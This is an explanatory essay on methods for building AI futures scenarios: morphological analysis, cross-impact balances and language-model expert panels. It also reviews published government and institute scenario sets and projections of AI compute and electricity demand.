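The AI field has a similar case. AGI might arrive without any growth in compute if algorithms improve enough. Most firms might reorganise around AI without such growth if the AI were only an assistant and needed little compute. The maximalist also accepts that most firms could reorganise around AGI. But running AGI in most firms might well take more compute than would be available without growth. Rejecting the combination of AGI, no compute growth and reorganisation in most firms would remove three more configurations from the maximalist's list, leaving 85.

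Checking every triple is rarely worth the effort. The AI field has 216 of them, so it would be quicker to read all 162 configurations. Kempf suggests checking triples only from sets of three factors that are likely to conflict, such as the length, accommodation and cost of a holiday. After the pair check had left 4,641 holidays, he judged 678 triples from the selected sets and rejected 144, which left 1,786 holidays. Russell Rhyne, an earlier user of the method, read each surviving configuration instead. That works well if the pair check has left a few dozen, as it often does.

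### How much can one judgement remove?

Ruling out a single pair can also remove too many configurations. *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* describes a field of threats to Norway that Johansen developed for the country's defence planners. It had 768 configurations and 176 pairs, and only 12 of the configurations remained.

One of the rejected pairs, a state taking military control of all Norwegian territory, involves no contradiction. The analysts rejected it because they thought that only Russia might attempt it and that Russia lacked the military capacity, then and for the foreseeable future. They also assumed that overthrowing the Norwegian government would require control of the whole country, so their judgement about Russia's military also eliminated every future with a change of regime, leaving the most serious threats out of the analysis.

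Johansen recommends a sensitivity analysis of the individual judgements. In the AI field, if the skeptic allowed AGI together with most firms reorganised, the original list of 94 surviving combinations would grow to 110. Assessors should spend most of their time on disputed pairs like this one, which greatly change the number of survivors. They should also check whether any state is missing from all the surviving combinations, as "rule by none" was in the technosphere study.

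### The order of events and the final choice

A configuration describes a situation at one time, not how it came about. AGI and AI doing most research can appear together because AI took over research and then produced AGI, or because people built AGI and then handed research over to it. The table is the same in both cases, but a government would get a warning in the first that it would not get in the second. After the analysis, someone therefore has to write the sequence of events, as Haqq-Misra and colleagues did for their ten scenarios. Cross-impact balances add the direction of influence by scoring how each state promotes or hinders the others.

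The choice of survivors is also a judgement. Johansen merged his 12 into six classes of threat, from strategic attack to crime, although he cites advice that decision-makers can handle four scenarios at most. One simple rule is to count the factors on which two configurations differ and choose configurations that are far apart. But applying this rule only to the 74 configurations that the maximalist and the skeptic share would leave out the futures they disagree about. It would be better to add at least one from each person's own list, for example these:

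| Factor | Only the maximalist accepts | Only the skeptic accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI | AGI | AGI |
| Growth in compute | Fast | Slow |
| Customers' spending on AI | Large | Small |
| Firms reorganised around the best AI | Most | Few |
| AI research | Mostly by AI | Mostly by people |

Both futures have AGI by 2035, but they call for very different plans for power stations, employment and the oversight of AI research.

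## Cross-impact balances and panels of simulated experts

A cross-consistency assessment shows whether two states can exist together, but not how strongly one promotes or hinders the other. High demand for AI is compatible with both fast and slow growth in compute, so an assessor would keep both pairs, even though high demand makes fast growth more likely by bringing in money for chips. The assessment also doesn't show the direction of influence, and demand may affect compute more than compute affects demand. Cross-impact methods score each influence separately.

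### From a card game to probabilities

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed the original method, cross-impact analysis, in 1966. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, recalls that they first applied it in a card game called *Future*, which Kaiser Aluminum gave away for its centenary. Each card described an event and gave its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the probabilities of other events.

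Two years later, Gordon and a colleague programmed a computer to play this kind of game many times and count how often each event happened. In later versions, experts supplied conditional probabilities. Suppose event B raises the probability of event A from 25% to 60%. This raises the odds of A from 0.33 to 1.5, so the program multiplies them by 4.5 whenever B happens.

The experts' answers have to be coherent. If they have already taken B into account in their probability for A, then

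$$P(A\mid B)\le\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Ben, for example, gave a 40% chance that AI will do most office work by 2035 and a 50% chance that compute will keep growing at its recent pace. To be consistent, he can give at most a 0.4/0.5 = 80% chance that AI will do most office work by 2035 if compute keeps growing at that pace. An expert who exceeds this limit has to change one of the three probabilities, and Gordon considers what people learn from doing so one of the main benefits of the method.

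The drawback is the number of probabilities experts must estimate. With $n$ events there are $n^2-n$ influences, so 40 events have 1,560, and few experts can judge that many precisely.

### The cross-impact balance as an algorithm

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed the cross-impact balance in 2001. It asks for rough scores instead of probabilities. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, describes a procedure that comes down to four steps:

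1. List the factors and their states, as in a morphological field.
2. Score the influence of each state on each state of every other factor, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes).
3. Take a configuration and add up the scores that each state receives from the chosen states of the other factors.
4. Keep the configuration only if every chosen state scores at least as high as its alternatives. Then repeat steps 3 and 4 for all the other configurations.

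If $z_i$ is the chosen state of factor $i$, and $C_{ij}(k,l)$ is the influence of state $k$ of factor $i$ on state $l$ of factor $j$, a configuration is stable when

$$\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}(z_i,z_j)\;\ge\;\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}(z_i,l)$$

for every factor $j$ and every alternative state $l$.

In an invented example, compute is ample or scarce, demand for AI is high or low, and regulation is strict or light. Each row shows how one state influences the states named at the top.

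| | Ample | Scarce | High | Low | Strict | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample compute | – | – | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Scarce compute | – | – | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| High demand | +2 | −2 | – | – | +1 | −1 |
| Low demand | −2 | +2 | – | – | −1 | +1 |
| Strict regulation | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | – | – |
| Light regulation | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | – | – |

Revenue from high demand pays for chips, and ample compute lowers prices. Strict regulation slows sales and the building of data centres. High demand also makes strict regulation more likely, because AI failures then affect more people. The scores for a state's effects on the alternatives within one factor add up to zero, as a reminder to the scorer that promoting one alternative means hindering another.

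None of these pairs is contradictory, so a cross-consistency assessment would keep all eight configurations. The balance is much stricter. Here is the check for ample compute, high demand and light regulation:

| Factor | Chosen state | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Ample: 2 + 1 = 3 | Scarce: −2 − 1 = −3 |
| Demand | High: 2 + 1 = 3 | Low: −2 − 1 = −3 |
| Regulation | Light: 0 − 1 = −1 | Strict: 0 + 1 = 1 |

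Light regulation scores less than strict regulation, so this configuration is unstable. With strict regulation, ample compute and high demand each score 2 − 1 = 1 and their alternatives score −1, so the boom is stable. The only other stable configuration is a slump with scarce compute, low demand and light regulation.

Suppose a second person agrees with every score except one, and thinks strict regulation hinders high demand by −3 (and promotes low demand by +3). In the boom, high demand then scores 2 − 3 = −1 against +1 for low demand, so the boom is no longer stable and only the slump remains. Comparing the two matrices shows that this score is the crux of their disagreement. Both people could still forecast high demand for 2030, but one would expect it to last while the other would expect regulation to end it.

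### Where unstable configurations lead

Analysts can also follow an unstable configuration to see where it ends. The usual rule moves every factor at once to its highest-scoring state and repeats until nothing changes. In the original example, two of the eight configurations end in the boom and two in the slump, counting the boom and slump themselves. The other four end up alternating forever between scarce compute with high demand and ample compute with low demand.

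Another rule changes only the factor whose chosen state scores furthest below that factor's highest-scoring state. Under this rule, four configurations end in the boom and four in the slump. Weimer-Jehle defines the weight of a stable configuration as the number of configurations that end in it. The rules he describes all give the same stable configurations but can give different weights, so a weight depends partly on the rule.

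Larger matrices can reveal links that nobody entered. In Weimer-Jehle's example of five acquaintances who influence each other's opinions, only two of the 243 configurations are stable. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly.

### Eleven stable futures out of four million

The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research group, has applied the method to the whole world in 2040. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence et al., 2025) describes a model with 11 factors, including the economy, energy, inequality and conflict, and a total of 45 states. None of the factors is AI itself, and the closest is the rollout of information technology. The team scored more than 1,800 influences between states. Of the 4.05 million possible configurations, only 11 were stable.

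| Type of future | Stable configurations | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| "Illiberal Decline": poverty, authoritarianism and violence | 9 | 3.04 million |
| "Mad Max": social and economic collapse | 1 | 540,000 |
| "Hope": strong democracy, guided growth and clean technology | 1 | 11,000 |

The weights leave about 460,000 configurations unaccounted for, which presumably end in cycles.

The nine declines are more alike than they look in the table. They fall into four groups whose members differ in only one factor, such as how much the world warms. Since all the other factors are the same, that factor's differing states must have tied scores. Changing one score by a point could break a tie and remove a stable configuration, although a very similar one would probably remain. The Hope configuration is less sensitive to such changes, because each of its states outscores every alternative by at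 least two points.

The method doesn't show that the stable configurations are the world's most probable futures, as Homer-Dixon and colleagues call them. A configuration's weight counts every starting configuration equally, including ones that look nothing like the present, and depends on how finely the builders divided each factor. Weights have also changed between versions of the model. *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) used a rule that moves one factor at a time and excludes impossible jumps, and it gave Hope a weight of about 52,000. By August, *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) put that weight at roughly 67,000 and had 10 stable configurations. In the August version, today's world ends in deterioration unless people intervene, which is a more informative result for planners than the weights.

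The 2025 team expected errors in the scores to cancel out because they would be mostly unbiased. This is doubtful when one team supplies all the scores, since people who share an outlook may err in the same direction. The team acknowledges that it cannot represent every worldview, and plans to publish the matrix so that others can enter their own scores.

For the August version, the institute also had Anthropic's Claude fill in its own matrix. 40% of Claude's scores matched the team's exactly and 86% were within one point, but its matrix had six stable configurations, compared with 10 in the team's. One was nearly identical to Hope and the other five were bad. This somewhat supports the Hope result, but the two matrices weren't fully independent because the team had first taught Claude how the model works. It would help to know how closely a second human team would have matched the first.

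### A language model as the whole panel

Filling in such a matrix takes experts a long time. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, had a single language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play all the experts. Their procedure, which they tested on Germany's energy transition to 2050, has five steps:

1. Five simulated experts, covering policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context, agree on the factors and their states.
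2. They debate each influence and agree on a score and a confidence level from 1 to 5.
3. A program simulates 10,000 pathways in five-year periods, randomly varying the scores more where confidence was lower.
4. Ten simulated stakeholders, such as industry, unions and consumers, compare four of the pathways and choose one.
5. Three simulated modelling experts turn the chosen pathway into numbers, such as emissions and carbon prices.

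The panel chose 15 factors with three states each, which makes about 14.3 million configurations and 1,890 scores. In the chosen pathway, Germany approaches net-zero emissions with little use of hydrogen and tightens its climate policy only in 2045. This pathway is not a forecast, because the stakeholders were instructed to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050, and the date of the policy change came from a random draw.

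Ross and Ross kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts, so a reader can look up the reason for any score. They also added random shocks to see which results still held, and had the simulated panels review the pathways for plausibility. These checks can reveal unexplained scores or fragile results, but not whether real experts would have given similar scores. Ross and Ross report no comparison with a human panel.

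The procedure also hides disagreement. The experts must argue but also agree on one score for each influence, so dissent remains only in the transcripts. Randomly varying the scores doesn't recover this disagreement, because each score changes independently, whereas a person with a different worldview would change many related scores together.

False confidence would make this worse. In the small AI example, the boom is stable as long as strict regulation's influence on high demand is no lower than −2. Suppose a panel agrees on −1. Ross and Ross use a standard deviation of 1.5 for scores with the lowest confidence and 0.2 for those with the highest. If the score follows a normal curve and low demand always gets the opposite score, the boom fails in about 25% of draws at the lowest confidence and in fewer than one in a million at the highest. A panel of near-identical simulated experts could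 easily report high confidence in a score that real people dispute.

### Thousands of personas with one opinion

An experiment at the Bank of Italy suggests that simulated experts can be nearly identical. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) gave 2,368 descriptions of economists and other experts to the language model GPT-4o. Each persona answered 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, from 2013 to 2025, with the economic data available at the time. The questions covered inflation, core inflation (which leaves out volatile prices such as energy and food), growth and unemployment.

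The median persona was about as accurate as the median human. For the rounds up to 2023, their average errors were the same in about half of the 16 comparisons. GPT-4o's training data could have included some of those outcomes, but accuracy was also broadly similar in the six later rounds, whose outcomes could not have been in the training data.

The spread of the forecasts was completely different. Iadisernia and Camassa measured it by the interquartile range, the distance between the bottom and top of the middle half of the forecasts. For the personas it was about two orders of magnitude smaller than for the humans. In most cases the typical range was zero, meaning that at least half the personas gave exactly the same number. The standard deviation, which also counts the outlying answers, shows a smaller but still large gap:

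| Forecast | Standard deviation, personas | Standard deviation, humans |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current year | 0.030 | 0.164 |
| Growth, next year | 0.048 | 0.257 |
| Unemployment, long term | 0.024 | 0.582 |

Deleting the personas from the instructions made no measurable difference to accuracy. The descriptions seem to have added very little.

The design probably explains some of the uniformity. All the personas in a round saw the same data, and the researchers had kept only neutral descriptions. They rejected, for example, a technologist who distrusted central banks and an economist who was optimistic about American growth. The experiment shows that thousands of different biographies are not enough to produce disagreement, but it leaves open whether a language model can represent opposing worldviews, because personas like the rejected ones might have disagreed.

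The uniformity may not matter much to someone who only wants an accurate median. But scenario builders need to know which assumptions people dispute, and a panel like this would show agreement on nearly all of them. Some of the spread in human answers is noise or carelessness, but a uniform panel also removes the useful disagreement, so nobody can study it. The same problem could affect language models asked to predict cruxes.

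### What might restore disagreement?

The most promising method so far is to give the model a real person's past answers. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officers behind 6,075 responses to a business survey and predict how optimistic each officer had been about the US economy. The spread of the simulated scores averaged only 26% of the human spread for officers with no earlier answers, but was 90% for officers whose earlier answers the model could see.

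Giving each simulated expert a real person's history therefore preserves disagreement far better than giving it a job description, but somebody has to survey those people first. The approach is thus more useful for updating a human panel between surveys than for replacing it. It also may not work as well for a matrix of influences as for a single optimism score.

Using several different models is easier, and Ross and Ross mention a "council-of-AIs" as an option. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) reports that discussion slightly improved the forecasts of groups of different models, but not of groups of copies of one model. The improvement was statistically significant only when the different models also shared the same information. This gain in accuracy doesn't show that the models held different worldviews.

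Models from different companies may also be less independent than they look. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that they choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make similar mistakes, so choosing the best model from each company may not add much variety. However, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reports that the measured excess agreement can almost vanish when an analyst changes the definition of independence or the set of models and questions.

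Researchers can also give each simulated expert different evidence. The 2026 survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cites a study in which this prevented herding and led to more substantial revisions than shared evidence did. It made little difference in the deliberation experiment, perhaps because the information hadn't improved the models' forecasts in the first place.

Whatever the method, researchers have to compare the simulated experts with real ones. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) were concerned about the lack of evidence for using language models in place of experts, but many wanted to test the idea. For AI scenarios, a test could start by giving simulated experts the published forecasts and arguments of real forecasters who disagree, such as Kokotajlo and Narayanan. Each simulated expert would fill in a separate matrix,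 without having to reach consensus. The real forecasters could then score a sample of the same influences, including those that determine which configurations are stable, and the researchers could check whether the simulated experts disagreed about the same influences as the real ones.

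## AI scenario sets published by governments and institutes

Panels of real people can lack independence too. Governments and institutes have published several sets of AI scenarios since 2025, and some people worked on more than one.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives officials five scenarios for testing their policies. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes four. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, describes five.

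| | Government Office for Science | Hobbs and colleagues | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching variables | Six factors, each scored from 1 to 5 | Speed of progress in AI capability | Nine events that happen or don't |
| Scenarios | Five | Four, with eight variants | Five, with two endings each |
| People consulted | 13 government bodies and 16 outside experts | Nine specialists in computer science or robotics, then a wider expert group | 20 experts, none working in industry |
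| Horizon | 2030, with notes on 2040 | Mid-2030 | Year by year into the early 2030s |
| Probabilities | None | None | None |

A 2025 RAND report describes eight geopolitical futures that could result from the development of AGI. They differ in how centralised that development is and whether the outcome favours the United States. In "Cold War 2", for example, decentralised development strengthens American rivals, especially China, while in "The New '90s" centralised development strengthens the United States. RAND's newsletter also describes "The Corked Bottle", in which the world stops developing AGI after a large AI malfunction.

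### Branches that follow outcomes

All four sets divide their scenarios by outcome rather than by worldview. The OECD set is the clearest example. Its scenarios are Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates, and Hobbs and colleagues give several possible causes for each. For example, progress could stall because today's methods reach a technical limit, investors leave, or governments or a cautious public hold it back.

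Someone who thinks AI needs a new research paradigm and someone who is pessimistic about AI companies' finances could both choose the Progress Stalls scenario. The first would change their mind after a research breakthrough, and the second after a good year for revenue. A scenario that describes only an outcome can hide this disagreement, just as a median forecast date can.

Leaving out probabilities also hides which scenarios the experts thought most likely. When Hobbs and colleagues asked their nine experts what they expected by 2030, the answers matched the middle two of the four scenarios, Progress Slows and Progress Continues, although all nine thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Readers would not guess these expectations from the scenarios themselves, which are equal in length.

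### What the UK changed after 2023

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* presents the UK's first set of scenarios, which dates from 2023. The team chose five uncertain factors with two extreme outcomes each, making 32 combinations. It used workshops and morphological analysis to remove the incoherent ones, and experts then chose the final five by voting on a shortlist of 13. More than 70 experts took part, and a separate exercise collected the public's views.

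The 2026 team kept most of this framework but separated job losses from adoption, since firms can use AI widely without dismissing many people. It scored its five scenarios on the resulting six factors. A high score for distribution means many companies compete and access is wide, and a high score for security means AI stays under control and misuse is limited.

| | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
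|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Augmented Growth is a new scenario in which AI can do most of a remote employee's work, but people stay involved and the economy booms. The other four scenarios have close predecessors, though some of their scores changed a lot. Take-Off scores 1 for safety, down from its predecessor's 4. The team raised the adoption score for Transformation Economy from its predecessor's 3 to 5, because AI cannot displace as many workers as the scenario describes unless many firms use it. The first team had missed the tension between that much displacement and an adoption score of 3 in its checks.

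The team also renamed "AI Disappoints" as Slow Burn, because it now thought AI unlikely to disappoint conclusively.

### Nine events and 512 futures

The Centre for Future Generations narrowed 25 factors to nine and turned each into an event with a definite threshold. In one, AI makes AI research at least three times faster. In another, at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, sign a binding agreement to restrict AI development.

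Nine such events can combine in $2^9=512$ ways. The centre discarded some combinations, grouped the rest into about ten narratives, and revised these after comments from experts. Wolf (2025), in *Advanced AI Futures*, describes the finished set with only two variables, the pace of progress and how centralised development is, so most of the nine events apparently did little to distinguish the final scenarios.

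The centre published four rules for discarding combinations. Taken literally, they leave 210 of the original 512. AI speeds up research threefold in half of the original combinations, but in 168 (80%) of those that remain. These counts aren't probabilities, but a team that picks scenarios from the shorter list will mostly see ones in which AI speeds up research threefold.

Two of the rules are hard to defend. One discards every future in which AI has not tripled the speed of research and nobody can reliably align highly capable AI. Both conditions held in April 2025, when the centre finished its work. The centre reasoned that alignment matters less without automated research, but that is a reason to leave alignment out of those scenarios rather than discard them.

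The other rule excludes futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, exist without large-scale misuse. The centre left out this case "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse was more relevant to policy and the set had to stay small. The pair of states printed beside the rule describes the opposite case, in which guardrails fail, so the published coding is probably a mistake.

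A third rule excludes as unrealistic any future in which the American and Chinese governments are in an escalating race but AI research is not automated. Open Frontier, one of the UK's five main scenarios, comes close to such a future. In it, the world splits into American and Chinese spheres of influence, and AI speeds up research without fully automating it.

### Assumptions that every scenario shares

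The Government Office for Science lists findings that recur across most or all of its scenarios. The first is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. But the team had defined the lowest capability score as AI substantially more capable than today's, so every scenario had to show an increase. Even the lowest adoption score means widespread use, and countries still compete over AI at the highest cooperation score. The findings that adoption and global competition will continue therefore also follow from how the team defined the scores.

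Another finding is that a few companies will continue to dominate the most advanced AI. This does not hold in the Open Frontier scenario, where many companies and countries compete at the frontier.

Agreement between scenarios by the same authors is weak evidence. Suppose five teams each write one scenario independently, and each has an even chance of including some feature. The chance that all five include it is $(1/2)^5$, or about 3%, so finding it in all five is informative. If one team writes all five scenarios and has an even chance of taking the feature for granted, it will appear in all five half the time, and five matching scenarios are then little more informative than one.

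Agreement between sets is somewhat better evidence, but the sets aren't independent. Hamish Hobbs drafted the OECD paper, commented on the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios and advised the UK team. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland also commented on the centre's scenarios, and the centre used projections from *AI 2027* as a ceiling for its estimates of the largest training runs. The UK report cites the OECD paper, and its Take-Off scenario repeats the paper's sentence about robots that handle "complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments" but omits the qualification that most of them would still lag behind humans.

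The most important shared assumption is that adoption follows capability. In the UK table, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. The Government Office for Science accepts that law, culture or the difficulty of reorganising firms could keep adoption of highly capable AI low, but none of its scenarios covers this possibility.

The Centre for Future Generations considered rapid uptake and job losses as factors, then dropped both because it thought they depended largely on other factors, such as what AI can do. Hobbs and colleagues mention that rapid progress could coincide with slow adoption, but none of their eight variants is about this combination. The UK report's list of limitations mentions a future in which AGI arrives soon but has limited economic effects, but none of its scenarios covers it.

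### Is business as usual impossible?

The Centre for Future Generations claims that business as usual is impossible in all five of its scenarios. This claim is hardest to defend in The Plateau, especially in its ending "A Bright Winter", where a very large training run in 2027 brings limited returns and nobody trains new large models from 2028. Companies that had borrowed to build data centres would certainly be affected, but a labour ministry or a school system might manage with much the same policies as before.

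The way the centre chose its scenarios also favours the claim, because a set chosen to provoke new policy will contain few futures that need none. The centre discarded combinations that it considered irrelevant to strategic decisions, and a future in which governments need to change very little is an obvious candidate for removal. It also left out the futures in which open-weight models are harmless, though it did not consider them unlikely.

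The UK's Slow Burn scenario is closer to business as usual. AI adds little to growth, job losses stay mostly in junior and routine roles, and defences generally keep pace with cyberattacks. The Government Office for Science suggests that if adoption remains difficult, AI's economic legacy could resemble that of computers and communications technology in the 1990s. Hostile states still use AI agents to persuade voters, and an AI market crash temporarily slows growth.

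The claim is therefore too strong if it means that every policy area must change. A more convincing reading is that every government will face some new problem, but the evidence for either reading has to come from outside the five scenarios.

### Branches that events have overtaken

The OECD set is the easiest to test because its scenarios include numbers. Hobbs and colleagues started from METR's finding that AI could complete software tasks that take people 137 minutes with a 50% success rate. They extended the trend in task length to mid-2030 in four ways.

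| Scenario | Assumption | Task length by mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | The length doubles once and stops | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | The length doubles every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month |

The calculation counts a month as 43,830 minutes, so each day is 24 hours long. The 24 days are therefore about 576 hours of human work, or 72 eight-hour working days.

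The Government Office for Science reports that METR's figure had reached 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. That was three times the 2030 level in Progress Stalls, and also ahead of the other three paths. Starting from 137 minutes in mid-2025, the figure would take about 17 months to reach 12 hours on the continuing path and about 16 on the accelerating one, which means late 2026 at the earliest.

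The length of task that AI models can complete with 80% success, a stricter measure, has also risen, which makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke. Hobbs and colleagues put this length at 26 minutes, and by the spring of 2026 METR had measured a model at more than three hours. Both figures cover only software, so they do not show whether progress has stalled in other fields, such as robotics.

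For software, Progress Stalls is no longer a tenable description of AI in 2030. Progress could still stall, but AI would remain well above the level in that scenario. Progress Slows is tenable only if the slowdown is severe. Going from 12 hours in February 2026 to 48 hours in mid-2030 would mean two doublings in 52 months, or one every 26 months, compared with one every seven months on the earlier trend.

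The UK's two slow scenarios are newer but have a similar problem. In both, AI in 2030 can do coding and similar tasks that would take an experienced person days. Yet the Government Office for Science also cites early signs, which Epoch AI published in April 2026, that AI could already do some coding tasks that would take a person weeks.

It is too early to reject The Plateau, because the disappointing training run it describes happens in 2027. The spending slowdown it projects had not begun by 2025. The largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025.

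The events of 2026 are much stronger evidence against the slow scenarios' assumptions about capability than against their assumptions about adoption. One could fix Slow Burn by raising its capability score to 3 and leaving its adoption score at 1. It would then describe the future that economic skeptics expect, which the UK set lacks.

When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set for health policy, it assumed highly capable AI and treated the depth of adoption as uncertain. The three scenarios it chose, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, have adoption scores of 4, 5 and 4. Its planners could compare fast adoption with very fast adoption, but had no scenario in which highly capable AI exists and hospitals hardly use it.

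## Scenarios for AI computing power and electricity

The three scenarios that Britain's health planners chose all assume highly capable AI, and therefore enough chips and electricity to run it. Both are easier to measure than adoption, but forecasters still disagree about how fast each can grow and for how long.

### What is growing, and how fast

"Compute growth" can refer to the chips companies buy, the chips they already have, or the compute they use in one large training run. Epoch AI's estimates for these are far apart:

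| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold since 2024 |
| Computing power of all installed AI chips | 3-fold in 2025 |
| Compute in the largest training runs | 5-fold since 2020 |
| Number of chips in leading AI supercomputers | 1.6-fold |
| Share of chips' peak speed used in training | 1.1-fold |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold in the latest year |

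Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the rates for sales and training runs. Sales grew much faster in 2023, roughly 6-fold, according to Epoch AI. Growth has shown signs of slowing further since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

Small revisions to an estimated doubling time matter over several years. According to a January 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, global capacity was doubling every seven months. The October estimate for new capacity was nine months, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Over five years, doubling every seven months gives 380-fold growth, while every nine months gives about 100-fold.

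Leading AI systems gain computing power from more powerful chips as well as from more chips. *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, an account of an Epoch study in the newsletter Superintelligence, reports that the computing power of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, while their number of chips grew 1.6-fold. Computing power per chip must therefore also have grown about 1.6-fold a year.

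Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth in computing power used for training runs to using more chips. Total growth is the product of growth in the number of chips, their speed and the length of runs, so the 40% is a share of the logarithm of total growth. If total growth is 5-fold a year, the number of chips grows about $5^{0.4}=1.9$-fold, which leaves 2.6-fold for faster chips and longer runs together.

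Training runs cannot keep getting longer, because a developer who trains for years ends up with an outdated model. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses one year as a soft upper limit. If longer runs contribute a factor of 1.5 to the yearly growth in training compute, that growth falls from 5-fold to about 3.3-fold once runs stop getting longer, even if developers buy chips as fast as before.

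The largest runs are also growing twice as fast as chip sales, so they take a rising share of new supply. This could continue for some years because, as Epoch AI points out, the top laboratories don't use much of the world's AI compute.

Most of the energy used for AI now goes to running models rather than training them. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post by a reviewer of the International Energy Agency's work, quotes the agency as calling this shift decisive. Raw arithmetic speed is a poor measure of the capacity to run models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity to run agents, measured to include memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. A scenario that counted only arithmetic operations would have left out more than a third of that growth in logarithmic terms.

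### Which limit binds?

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, describes several simultaneous shortages in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026). The agency expects high-bandwidth memory, an essential component of AI chips, to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027. Factories that package memory and processors together are another bottleneck.

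Electricity equipment takes longer to get. *The IEA Weighs in* gives lead times of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centres than the grids can currently support, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Some developers in the United States want to generate their own power from gas. To do so reliably, they would have to build 30% to 70% extra capacity, and they would face the same wait for turbines.

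Scaling maximalists expect more compute to produce AGI, and they expect customers to pay for it. They therefore have the most reason to treat the supply of chips and electricity as the main limit on AI.

An economic skeptic would look first at capital. The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects this to rise by another 75% in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* calculated in June that by the third quarter, five of them were on course to invest more than their operations bring in. After that, they depend on lenders and shareholders, who will want to see revenue.

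Paradigm-shift advocates also expect the money to run short, but because larger training runs will stop producing much better models. They think the real shortage is of ideas. These pairings follow from each side's arguments, and individuals may well see it differently. Sarma and colleagues think compute trends have predictive value because those trends follow from the economics of hardware.

Efficiency is harder to assign to a worldview, because it can reduce or increase electricity use. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would use less than 4 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, under 1% of what data centres use. But agents and video generation can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026)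 concludes that the projected growth in electricity use depends on such new uses. A skeptic who doubts that many people will want these uses should expect efficiency to reduce demand for power, while a maximalist should expect it to increase demand.

### From chips to electricity

A year's electricity use is the product of the number of chips $N$, the power each draws at full load $p$, average utilisation $u$ and an overhead factor $o$ for everything else in the building:

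$$E=N\times p\times u\times o\times 8{,}760\text{ hours}$$

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, at New Carlisle in the United States, has the computing power of 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts (GW). That is about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, although an H100 draws only 0.7 kilowatts. Part of the difference comes from the rest of the servers, networking, cooling and any spare capacity. It also depends on the type of chip, because an "H100-equivalent" is a unit of computing power, and other chips use more or less electricity to provide it.

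The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. If each needed as much power as one at New Carlisle and ran at 70% of capacity, together they would use about 145 TWh a year.

Cooling takes about 7% of the electricity in an efficient large data centre and over 30% in a less efficient company-owned one, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025).

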